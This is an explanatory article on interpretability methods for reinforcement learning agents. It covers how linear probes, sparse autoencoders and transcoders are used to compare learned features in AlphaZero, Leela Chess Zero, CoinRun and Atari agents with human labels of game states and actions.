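# Checking whether learned features in reinforcement learning agents match human labels of game states and actions

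## What is being compared: the agent's features and human labels

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to collect more reward in the long run. Such agents play chess and Go better than any human, using knowledge that nobody wrote down. That knowledge is in the numbers a neural network computes between receiving a position and picking a move. Researchers search these numbers for quantities that seem to track something a person could name, such as "the king is in check" or "an enemy is near", and label them with that name. The label is a guess about the network, and it can fail in at least two ways. The quantity may track something that only tends to accompany the named thing, or it may track the named thing perfectly while the agent's choices depend on something else.

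### How a game-playing agent works

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a chess position or the picture on a screen. The network passes it through a series of layers and produces two outputs. One is the policy, a probability for every action the agent could take. The other is the value, an estimate of future reward, which is computed by the value function. Chess gives no reward until the game is over, so the value is the expected result. The two outputs usually share most of the network. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, twenty layers feed both a small "policy head" and a small "value head", as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues describe in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). A feature computed in the shared layers can therefore affect one output and barely affect the other.

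AlphaZero pairs this network with a search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from a network with random weights and had it play against itself. Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search plays out many continuations in simulation, favouring moves that it has seldom tried, that the policy rates highly and that have led to positions with a high value. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of move probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from π rather than from the policy's own probabilities p. Once the game has ended with result z (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), training changes the network's weights θ so as to reduce

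$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

on the positions of that game. The squared error pulls the value v towards the actual result, the logarithmic term pulls the policy towards what the search preferred, and the last term just keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the search in the next games. No human game enters at any point.

Much of the recent work on chess uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero. Its newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models, with one token for each of the 64 squares. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Calling the released network a "reinforcement learning agent" stretches the term slightly. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Leela's developers trained it on the search statistics and results of recorded self-play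 games, not in a continuous loop of play and training. Its training targets are still the same in kind as AlphaZero's, and so is what researchers are trying to explain.

McGrath and colleagues deliberately studied the network without the search, and other feature studies mostly do the same. When such a study reports that a feature goes with an action, the action is normally the move that the network alone rates highest. The full program may play a different move, because the policy provides only a "first glance" at the moves, in the words of *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), and the search can change the choice. The network can still play on its own. The documentation of Leela Chess Zero lists a "policyhead" mode that evaluates a single position and plays the network's highest-rated move, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that the policy network already plays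 strongly without search.

### Activations, and why single neurons mix meanings

For each observation, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. In the AlphaZero network, each layer's list has 16,384 entries, 256 for each square of the board. Each entry is the activation of one neuron, or unit. Looking at what makes a neuron's activation large sometimes shows what the neuron represents, but often a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

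*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses small networks to show how neurons can come to respond to more than one feature. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with each other, so when one is on, others look slightly on as well. This interference does little harm if each feature is rarely on. One toy network had only two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features were on most of the time, the trained network represented only the two most important ones. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A neuron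 is only one axis of the space, and five directions in a plane cannot all lie along two axes, so some neurons respond to more than one feature.

On this view, a feature is a direction, and it is active to the extent that the activations point along it. Elhage and colleagues also considered defining a feature as a property that humans understand, but they doubted this definition because a network may well use properties nobody yet understands. A feature therefore may not match any human label. Studies of game agents use the word "feature" even more loosely, applying it to single units and clusters of states as well as to directions.

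### Where the features come from

A linear probe starts with a human concept label, which is a property of the game state or the chosen action that a computer can evaluate. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function from the position to a number. For example, "the player has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while a mobility score takes graded values. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of the activations x, written w·x + b, to predict the label. The weights w define a direction, and that direction is the feature. Interpreting a good prediction requires control tests, such as fitting the same probe to the raw board.

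The remaining methods first find structure in the activations and then compare it with human labels. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a large table of activations from many positions as the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries. One holds a handful of activation patterns, and the other records how strongly each pattern is present in each case. McGrath and colleagues applied it to AlphaZero and found patterns related to the choice of move.

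Clustering sorts whole states into groups with similar activations. An early example, *Graying the black box* (2016), took 120,000 states from an agent playing Atari games, each with 512 activations from the last hidden layer, and mapped them with t-SNE so that people could pick out clusters by eye. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) raises two good objections to this approach: the t-SNE map changes drastically with the random seed, and because Atari scenes are fixed, it is impossible to tell whether states were grouped by meaning or by appearance. The paper instead trains a clustering module along with the agent, on games with randomly generated levels. The resulting clusters are stable, but the module also feeds the cluster's identity back into the policy, so the clusters are partly built into the agent by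 the method.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a long list of features, of which only a few are on at a time. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, write out the basic version for policies that control robot arms. With slightly simpler notation, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are

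$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,u_i,$$

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x).$$

Here x is a vector of d activations, and the encoder turns it into m numbers, with m larger than d. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely off. The decoder multiplies each unit-length direction u_i by f_i(x) and adds up the results. The autoencoder is fitted without labels, using a loss that penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and total feature activity. A larger λ leaves fewer features on. Without the activity penalty, the autoencoder could spread every vector over all its features, and there would be little reason to expect any one feature to stand for a single thing.

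Some sparse autoencoders are trained to favour features that relate to the agent's actions. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent for the Game of Hidden Rules, where the player sorts objects into buckets and has to infer the rule from which moves the game accepts. The autoencoder's loss includes an extra term that favours features from which a linear map can reconstruct the agent's preferences among actions. This makes the features more likely to match actions in any later comparison.

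A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce a layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore represent parts of what the layer computes, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features represent parts of what is present at one point in the network. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) apply transcoders to MLP layers. The error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, and the sparsity penalty stays. In a blind comparison on a language model, they found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features, which is no real difference.

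The evidence is mixed on whether transcoders and sparse autoencoders improve on single neurons for interpreting game agents. Transcoders appear to help in Leela Chess Zero. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently a feature fired for the same sort of thing. Single neurons averaged 2.05 and transcoder features 4.15. But *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which studies an agent for the box-pushing puzzle, reports that for every interpretable feature a sparse autoencoder found, a single channel of the network already matched the concept about as well or better. Single neurons take little work to check, so it makes sense to check them first.

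### CoinRun and the four questions

CoinRun is a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles between them, including fixed buzzsaws and enemies that walk back and forth, kill the character on contact. The coin is the only reward. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The game generates each level from a random seed, so an agent trained on enough levels cannot succeed by memorising them. The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image centred on the character, with two squares painted into a corner to show the character's speed.

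Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a CoinRun agent that tends to fire when a buzzsaw is coming up, and labels it "buzzsaw ahead". Four different questions hide in the claim that the label is right:

1. Can the label be read from the activations?
2. Does one feature fire when, and only when, the label is true?
3. Does its firing predict the jump?
4. Does removing it change the jump?

These are different questions, not increasingly rigorous versions of the same one. In an invented example with 1,000 frames of play, a buzzsaw is ahead in 100 of them.

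A probe might recover the buzzsaw label almost without error by adding up a dozen units, such as one sensitive to grey curves and another to shapes at floor level, even though no single feature matches the label. The best single feature might fire on 60 of the 100 buzzsaw frames and on 60 frames that show only the rounded end of a platform. A feature can also usually be right when it fires but miss almost all the cases. Lin and colleagues found a feature in Leela that marks the square from which the network's preferred move starts. It was correct in 88% of its firings, but it fired on only 1.7% of such squares.

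Now suppose the match is perfect, so that the feature fires on exactly those 100 frames. Say they come from ten buzzsaws, each in range for ten frames, and the agent presses jump once per buzzsaw. It jumps in 10 of the 100 frames, or 10%. In the other 900 frames it jumps 90 times to clear boxes, gaps and enemies, which is also 10%. Knowing that the feature is on doesn't help the researcher predict whether the agent is about to jump, because the label stays true for too long to indicate the timing. Removing the feature might still matter a great deal if the agent combines it with a separate measure of distance to decide when to jump, so a feature's failure to predict an action doesn't settle whether removing it would have an effect.

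A perfect match between a feature and a label also holds only for the levels where it was checked. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained on a version of CoinRun where the coin always lay next to a wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. On the training levels, a "coin" feature and an "end of the level" feature would have been active on much the same frames.

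Suppose instead that the feature fires only in the last frame before a buzzsaw, and that the agent jumps in 90% of those frames and 9% of all others. The feature now predicts the jump very well, but removing it may still not affect the jump, because the buzzsaw on the screen causes the feature to fire and causes the jump by some other route. For example, the feature might feed only the value head, where it lowers the estimated chance of reaching the coin, while the policy head uses a duplicate detector elsewhere. Duplicates are a practical concern, since Lin and colleagues found features with similar functions in several layers of Leela, and removing any single one had only a weak effect. McGrath and colleagues write that their own probes measure correlation "and not causation in any forms".

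Finally, even if removing the feature stops the jump, which shows that the agent acts through it, "buzzsaw ahead" may still be the wrong name. The same feature could fire for every obstacle, or could be closer to "jump now" than to anything about buzzsaws. What turns a feature on often differs from what the feature does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, interpreted sparse autoencoder features in a language model both by what activates them and by how they affect the output. Among features with a reliable interpretation of each kind, the two meanings differed for 70.7%. No comparable figure exists for a CoinRun agent, and the share could be lower in such a small game. Ahmed and colleagues handle the problem sensibly in their robots. They use a name to mean only that the feature is on when the concept is true, and for names about the robot's next movement, they force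 the feature on and watch whether the arm moves that way.

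## Writing the labels before looking at the features

Researchers can score the label "buzzsaw ahead" only after they write it as a rule that a computer can apply to every frame. The rule has to specify how many squares count as "ahead", whether a buzzsaw on another platform counts, and whether the label stays true while the character is in the air above the blade. Each choice changes the score a little, and a researcher who has already seen when the feature fires will tend to choose the definitions that best match it. Writing the rules before looking at the features prevents this. Fixing the whole list of labels in advance also helps, because labels that match no feature then stay in the results.

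### Where labels come from, and what they cost

The easiest labels to get come from the game program, which already tracks where everything is. This is harder with Atari games because their programs are closed, but their working memory is only 128 bytes, and the standard research software lets anyone read it at each step. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, worked out what many of these bytes mean by reading commented disassemblies (machine code turned back into readable instructions, with notes). They covered 22 games and about 300 variables, such as the position of the ball in Pong and the room number in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers can now label every frame automatically by reading these variables from memory.

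Often, though, a byte doesn't represent something a person would recognise. Some games pack an object's type and orientation into one byte, or add an offset to its position only when they draw it. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) decode the memory into a list of objects, each with a category, position and size. To find the decoding, they tracked objects on the screen by colour during play, looked for bytes that correlated with the objects' positions, and changed bytes to see what moved. Reading the memory is about 50 times faster than reading the screen, and the two methods mostly agree. They can disagree in Ms. Pac-Man because the ghosts blink, so the memory sometimes holds a ghost that the screen doesn't show. If a feature switches off when the ghost disappears from the screen, a label computed from memory counts this as a miss, even though the agent sees only the screen.

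Memory also does not contain the mazes of the Pac-Man games, so someone has to enter a map by hand before states can be labeled "dead end ahead". According to *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021), the full state in games with a paddle controller also includes the position of the paddle, which the memory does not record.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids the decoding problem by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, with positions and velocities as ordinary variables. Its object labels cover only what is on the screen and omit internal counters. The new programs only imitate the original games' behavior, and agents don't transfer directly between the two, so anyone who wants to explain an existing Atari agent still has to work from the original game's memory.

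In strategy games the raw state is complete but too detailed, so people have to decide what to count. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (*CausalXRL*, 2026) had experts name quantities in the small strategy game MicroRTS, such as the number of enemy barracks, and then computed them with fixed functions of the state. They preferred this to automatic concept discovery because people still have to group, prune and align the discovered concepts.

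Chess engines supply ready-made labels for vaguer ideas such as "king safety" and "mobility". McGrath and colleagues, who used terms from the engine Stockfish 8 to study AlphaZero, call this choice arbitrary, since other engines and other versions of Stockfish score the same position differently. Players of Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board, have named patterns of pieces that a program can place or detect without any judgement. These templates are more exact than engine scores, but they only work for concepts with a fixed shape.

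Expert annotation can cover everything else, but it is slow and experts disagree. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) had five good chess players rate 250 comments on 50 moves, which took each player about four hours. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the players reached 0.54 on whether a comment was correct and only 0.24 on whether it was relevant. Rating comments is a different task from labelling positions, but this agreement is low enough that a set of labels should come from at least two people, with their agreement reported.

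Written commentary is a plentiful but noisy source of labels. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected about 10,000 games of Go that volunteers had reviewed move by move, and labelled each position by whether its comment contained any of 30 common Go terms. They also wrote rules to label patterns a program can find on the board, such as a "wall", defined as four stones of one colour in a row. They then trained probes on two Go networks to predict both kinds of label, and measured the chance that a probe ranks a true case above a false one, where guessing would score 0.5. Probes for the rule-based labels averaged 0.96 and 0.98 on the two networks, while probes for the terms averaged only 0.68 and 0.70. Much of this gap comes from the comments used as labels, because reviewers mention things that never happened in the game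 and leave out what both players can plainly see. The probes for "opponents", a word included only as a control, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than those for "wall" or "eye". A probe can therefore do well on a word by detecting the kind of position in which reviewers tend to use it.

### State labels and action labels

A state label describes the position, whatever the agent does next, while an action label describes the agent's choice, such as "jumps" or "moves a pawn". The network has to output the action, so its last layers must encode the action whatever the reasons for it were. A feature in those layers that matches an action label may therefore reveal little about how the agent made the decision.

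In the simplest case this is exact. Suppose the policy is one linear layer on top of the last activations x, with a weight vector and a constant for each action:

$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_a \cdot x + b_a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(w_{a'} \cdot x + b_{a'})}$$

If the only actions are "jump" and "stay", the agent prefers to jump exactly when

$$(w_{\text{jump}} - w_{\text{stay}}) \cdot x + (b_{\text{jump}} - b_{\text{stay}}) > 0.$$

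This formula is a perfectly accurate linear probe for "about to jump", and it needs no training because its weights are the policy's own. It works equally well on an agent that jumps at buzzsaws and on one that jumps at anything grey. AlphaZero's policy head has more layers, so the formula doesn't carry over exactly, but the last shared layer must still hold enough information to determine the move. Selecting features for their relation to actions, as in the rule-guessing game, makes a match with an action label even less surprising.

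Comparing features with action labels is only partly circular. A match many layers before the output, or several steps before the action, is evidence about when the network selects the action. Action labels are also needed to test whether a state feature predicts what the agent does.

A state label can be nearly equivalent to an action label. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, trained probes for the Hex patterns at every layer of an AlphaZero-style network. A pattern was easiest to detect in the final layers when completing it would win the game, and in the middle layers when it only helped in the long run. In the winning positions, "the pattern is present" and "the agent is about to complete it" are nearly the same label for a strong agent. This overlap is a reason to measure how well each state label alone predicts the action before looking at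 any features.

### Negatives, base rates and splits

A feature's score depends as much on the cases where the label is false as on those where it is true. Suppose a researcher compares 100 frames with a buzzsaw ahead to 100 random frames. The buzzsaw frames might also have more enemies or show the character moving faster, and a probe could score well by using either difference. To rule these out, the researcher can compare each buzzsaw frame to a matched negative, which is the same frame with only the buzzsaw removed.

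Lovering and colleagues took a similar approach with their Hex boards. For positive examples, they placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For negative examples, they kept the same statistics but scattered the pattern's pieces at random, so counting pieces doesn't distinguish the two. Kim and colleagues did nearly the opposite with chess. They scored 200,000 positions with Stockfish 8 and, for each concept, took the top 5% as positives and the bottom 5% as negatives. This gives clear-cut examples, but positions at opposite ends of a king-safety scale probably differ in many other ways, including how many pieces are left. The comparison also leaves out the middle 90% of positions, where the label is hardest to apply.

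Matched negatives are fairly easy to make in the rewritten Atari games. JAXtari, by Delfosse and colleagues, lets the user move a single object between two steps of the game and redraws the screen from the new state. Chess is harder, because some concepts cannot change alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so "the queen can be captured" cannot become false without "in check" becoming true. Editing can also produce positions that never arise in play, where the network may behave oddly, so a careful test also includes ordinary negatives from real games.

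The base rate is how often the label is true in the data. If a buzzsaw is ahead in 100 of 1,000 frames, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time. Anand and colleagues dealt with this by dropping variables that hardly vary and by reporting the score of a classifier that always predicts the most common value. They also used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and is usually right when it predicts one.

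Another common remedy is to balance the data so that half the examples are positive. Guessing then scores 50%, which makes results easy to compare, but the score no longer reflects how rare the concept is. Suppose a probe is right on 95% of positives and 95% of negatives, and the concept occurs in 1% of real positions. In 10,000 positions, the probe correctly flags 95 of the 100 positives and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 negatives, so only 16% of the positions it flags are positive. A score on balanced data should therefore always be reported with the concept's natural base rate.

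The last decision is how to split the data into training and test sets. Each episode should go entirely into one set, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If a buzzsaw is in range for ten frames and a random split puts seven in training and three in testing, the probe can pass the test by memorizing that scene. Removing exact duplicates does not prevent this, since the frames differ by a few pixels. In CoinRun, each level should go entirely into one set, because episodes on the same level share scenery. Margins of error should also account for the similarity between frames, since a hundred frames from ten buzzsaws are closer to ten observations than to a hundred.

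A random split leaks less information between the training and test sets when the data include only a few positions from each game. McGrath and colleagues split their data by position, although they note elsewhere that successive positions are "strongly correlated". For numerical concepts, they drew about 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, fewer than two per game on average, so the leak is probably small. The 50,000 Atari frames that Anand and colleagues used for each set of probes come from far fewer separate episodes, and a random split of such data could badly inflate the scores.

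### Choosing labels that matter for decisions

A game state has endless properties, and most of them are irrelevant to what the agent should do. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a criterion: a concept is useful if, without it, the agent would confuse states that call for different actions. Let g(s) be the list of label values in state s, and π*(s) the best action there. The labels should satisfy

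$$\pi^*(s) \neq \pi^*(s') \;\Rightarrow\; g(s) \neq g(s').$$

In CoinRun, the label "the background is blue" isn't useful, because two frames that differ only in background call for the same action. "A buzzsaw is on the screen" is better but too coarse. It is true whether the buzzsaw is eight squares away or one, but the agent needs to jump only when it is one square away. Adding the label "the buzzsaw is within two squares" separates the two cases.

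Confusing two states can be a disaster or barely matter, so the criterion also has a graded form. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The distance between two states is the largest difference in Q over all actions, and the error of a set of labels is the largest distance between any two states that the labels fail to separate:

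$$D(s,s') = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|, \qquad \varepsilon(g) = \max_{s,s':\, g(s)=g(s')} D(s,s').$$

Raman and colleagues prove that the best agent that sees only the labels loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)² in expected reward compared with the best agent that sees everything. Here Q is taken under the best policy, and γ is the factor by which each further step reduces a reward. The bound justifies the approach, but it is too loose to be a useful estimate, since it equals 20,000ε at a typical γ of 0.99.

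The researchers made a bank of yes/no labels by splitting game variables at fixed thresholds. The bank has 12 labels for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and 228 for Pong. Their algorithm samples states from play and picks a limited number of labels from the bank. It minimises the total distance between pairs of states that the chosen labels don't separate, while separating most pairs that call for different actions. They then trained agents that saw only the chosen labels. With a quarter of each bank and perfectly accurate labels, their method beat random choice and two other baselines in four of five environments, by margins from 5% in the game Boxing to 159% in CartPole. It did poorly in Pong.

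These experiments use labels to build new agents, whereas the task here is to explain an existing one. The criterion still applies if Q comes from that agent's own policy, but it has two limitations. First, the most decision-relevant label is "the best action is to jump", which brings back the circularity, so the bank should contain only state labels. Second, the criterion can't distinguish between labels that separate the same states, such as "near the coin" and "near the end of the level" when the coin is always at the end.

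### Testing labels on unfamiliar positions: the Chess960 study

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels that match a network's activations in standard chess still match them in Chess960. Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so the ideas of chess still apply but memorised openings are no use. For standard chess, the researchers took positions for six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. For Chess960, experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept.

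The network is a transformer with 270 million parameters from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. It was trained to imitate Stockfish's assessments of positions from 10 million games, so it is not a reinforcement learning agent, but the method would be the same for a network trained by self-play.

Lomasov and colleagues compared three kinds of probe. The first is a "concept vector" v with few non-zero entries, chosen so that v·r⁺ is larger than v·r⁻, where r⁺ and r⁻ are activations from a position with the concept and one without it. The second is logistic regression, which also uses a weighted sum but outputs a probability. The third is a small neural network that takes the activations of all 79 tokens as input, instead of those of one token. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the first two after training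 on standard chess.

| Concept | Concept vector: standard chess | Concept vector: Chess960 | Logistic regression: standard chess | Logistic regression: Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
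| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

The third probe was less accurate throughout, at 57–67% on standard chess and 52–59% on Chess960. Accuracy fell for every concept with every probe, by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points. The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but only four of the 18 comparisons reach ten points.

Depth made a larger difference. The study probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers. Accuracy was typically 70–85% at layers 2 and 5, and 50–65% at layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess as people do and that the later ones drift towards "alien" representations. The network's input may explain part of this pattern, because it includes a move as well as a position, and the activations come from the move the network chose. Two of the six labels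 are about advancing pawns. If the chosen move pushes the a-pawn, a probe can detect this in an early layer simply because the move was in the input. High early accuracy on those two labels may therefore be another case of reading off the action.

The concept vector for knight outposts taken from standard chess is wrong 28% of the time in Chess960, compared with 16% in standard chess. The cause of this drop in accuracy is much less clear than its size. Lomasov and colleagues attribute it to memorised patterns, but the network is also weaker in Chess960, and a network that plays worse may represent every concept less clearly, including those it learned properly. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network of the same size. It made legal moves in 96% of Chess960 starting positions but picked Stockfish's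 top move in only 23% of them, against 56% of ordinary test positions. Part of that gap arises because a starting position offers many good moves.

Different experts also chose and annotated the two sets of positions, and they may have defined "centre control" differently. The sample is small too. Even if a test uses all 240 positions, an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about five and a half points, so the drop for centre control could be chance, although a fall in all 18 comparisons is unlikely to be. Probes trained only on Chess960 did worse still for several concepts. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these positions are harder for the network to parse, but those probes had fewer than 200 training positions and, in the simpler designs, 1,024 activations as inputs, so they would probably have done badly anyway.

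A better-controlled version would compute the outpost label with the same fixed rule in both kinds of chess and score only positions where the network still finds a good move. If accuracy fell as much as before, neither the annotators nor the network's general weakness could easily explain the drop, and the most likely cause would be reliance on familiar patterns from standard chess. If accuracy held up, there would be stronger evidence that the features correlate with the label, but the network might still not use the concept when it chooses a move.

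## Testing whether a concept can be read from the network

Several of the Chess960 probes were about 75% accurate. Whether that is good depends on how accurate the same kind of probe would be on the bare board, on a network with random weights, or with meaningless labels. A probing study needs these comparisons because the probe is itself trained, so it can score well for reasons unrelated to what the agent learned.

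### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe predicts a concept's value c from one layer's activations x, recorded over many positions. McGrath and colleagues find its weights w and constant b by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(g(x_n)-c_n\bigr)^2+\lambda\bigl(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\bigr)$$

over N training positions. For a numerical concept, g(x) is simply w·x + b. For a yes/no concept, a sigmoid function squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1. The term ‖w‖₁ adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and penalising it drives many of them to exactly zero, which is why the probe is called sparse. Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights, one for each activation in an AlphaZero layer, could easily fit accidents of the training data. The researcher picks λ by trying a few values on a separate validation set. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

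For numerical concepts, the usual score on the test positions is

$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_n (c_n-g(x_n))^2}{\sum_n (c_n-\bar c)^2},$$

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. For yes/no concepts on balanced data, McGrath and colleagues use twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing again scores 0, and 90% accuracy becomes 0.8. The researcher then fits a new probe for every layer, and for every checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training).

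### The AlphaZero chess study

McGrath and colleagues applied this procedure to game agents on a large scale, probing AlphaZero for 93 quantities from Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as "in check" and the number of isolated pawns. The positions came from human games. Each numerical concept had 100,000 training positions and 30,000 test positions, and each yes/no concept had at least 50,363 training positions. Using the same human positions for every checkpoint was a good choice, because positions from self-play would have changed as the agent improved, which could have changed the scores.

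McGrath and colleagues plot each concept's score against layer and training step, and call the result a "what-when-where plot". In many of these plots, scores stay low until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, they increase with depth over roughly the first ten layers and then level off. For Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all its other terms, r² is above 0.75 at layer 10 from 64,000 steps onwards. A second training run from a different random start gave similar plots.

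The rise across layers is gradual partly because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop at one end of a long diagonal takes several layers to reach the other end. A probe can therefore detect a threat to a queen in an earlier layer when the attacker is close than when it is far away.

In well-trained networks, some probe scores fall again in the later layers, including those for Stockfish's measures of material, imbalance (which compares the two sides' mix of pieces) and threats. The network may use these quantities in an intermediate step and then discard them, or it may keep them in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. Either way, a study that probed only the last layer would miss them. A few concepts score badly in every layer, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop.

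When a probe's largest errors have something in common, the network may be computing a slightly different quantity from the label. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of predictions of Stockfish's total score, about 15 positions, at layer 10 of the fully trained AlphaZero network. In 12 of them the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The proposed explanation is that Stockfish extends its search until an exchange of pieces is over, so its evaluation function can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, so they did not select it for its clear pattern. The explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing with a count of how often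 Black's queen can be captured in positions with ordinary errors.

McGrath and colleagues also asked how human concepts relate to the network's value output. They predicted that output from a list of concept values, c, with the model

$$\hat v = \tanh(w\cdot c+b),$$

where tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. With only the differences in piece counts as inputs, the weights settled near the values chess players use after 128,000 training steps. In a second model, with six Stockfish scores as inputs, material and space had weights clearly different from zero after only 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 and grew substantially from about 32,000. Imbalance ended up with almost no weight, which fits with its disappearance from the later layers.

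This second analysis describes the network's behaviour, not its internals. Its inputs are concept values computed from the board, so it would give the same weights for any two networks with the same value outputs, even if they worked differently inside. It also leaves out the policy, so it does little to explain why the agent picks a move.

The probes look inside the network, but they measure only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Testing a probe on held-out positions can't show whether it has found the labelled concept or another that usually accompanies it, because concepts that occur together in human chess will also occur together in the test set.

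### What a high score has to beat

Three baselines rule out simpler explanations for a high score. The easiest is to fit the same probe to the raw input. If the probe scores as well there, the network has not made the concept any easier to read. In AlphaZero, for example, a probe can recover each player's total material from the board itself, so a high score in a later layer is not evidence that the network learned to compute it.

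However, the raw-input baseline can be misleadingly low. The difference between the players' material is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, so an unrestricted linear probe could compute it perfectly from the input. Yet McGrath and colleagues found that their probes could predict it only after the network was trained. They attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which stops the probe from using enough of the board. Training had gathered the information into fewer numbers, which is a real change but a smaller one than one would infer from the scores.

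Recent work therefore recommends a tougher baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score R with a floor, the best score that several kinds of model achieve from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

$$U=\frac{R-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Garg applied this to Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. The linear probe on the network labelled squares as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, compared with 46% for chance. A model that used only the original colour of each disc, ignoring the later colour changes that are the difficult part of the game, could reach 80%.

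In chess, the ceiling is 1 for any label that a fixed rule computes from the position, because the network sees the whole position. The ceiling is lower for labels from human comments, and it can differ between datasets. In Garg's experiment on networks trained to combine the results of several studies, the probe's r² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still covered about 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling, so the lower r² is not good evidence that the network's representation got worse. A lower ceiling could also explain some of the drop in the Chess960 study. Computing a floor and a ceiling separately for each kind of chess would help to test this.

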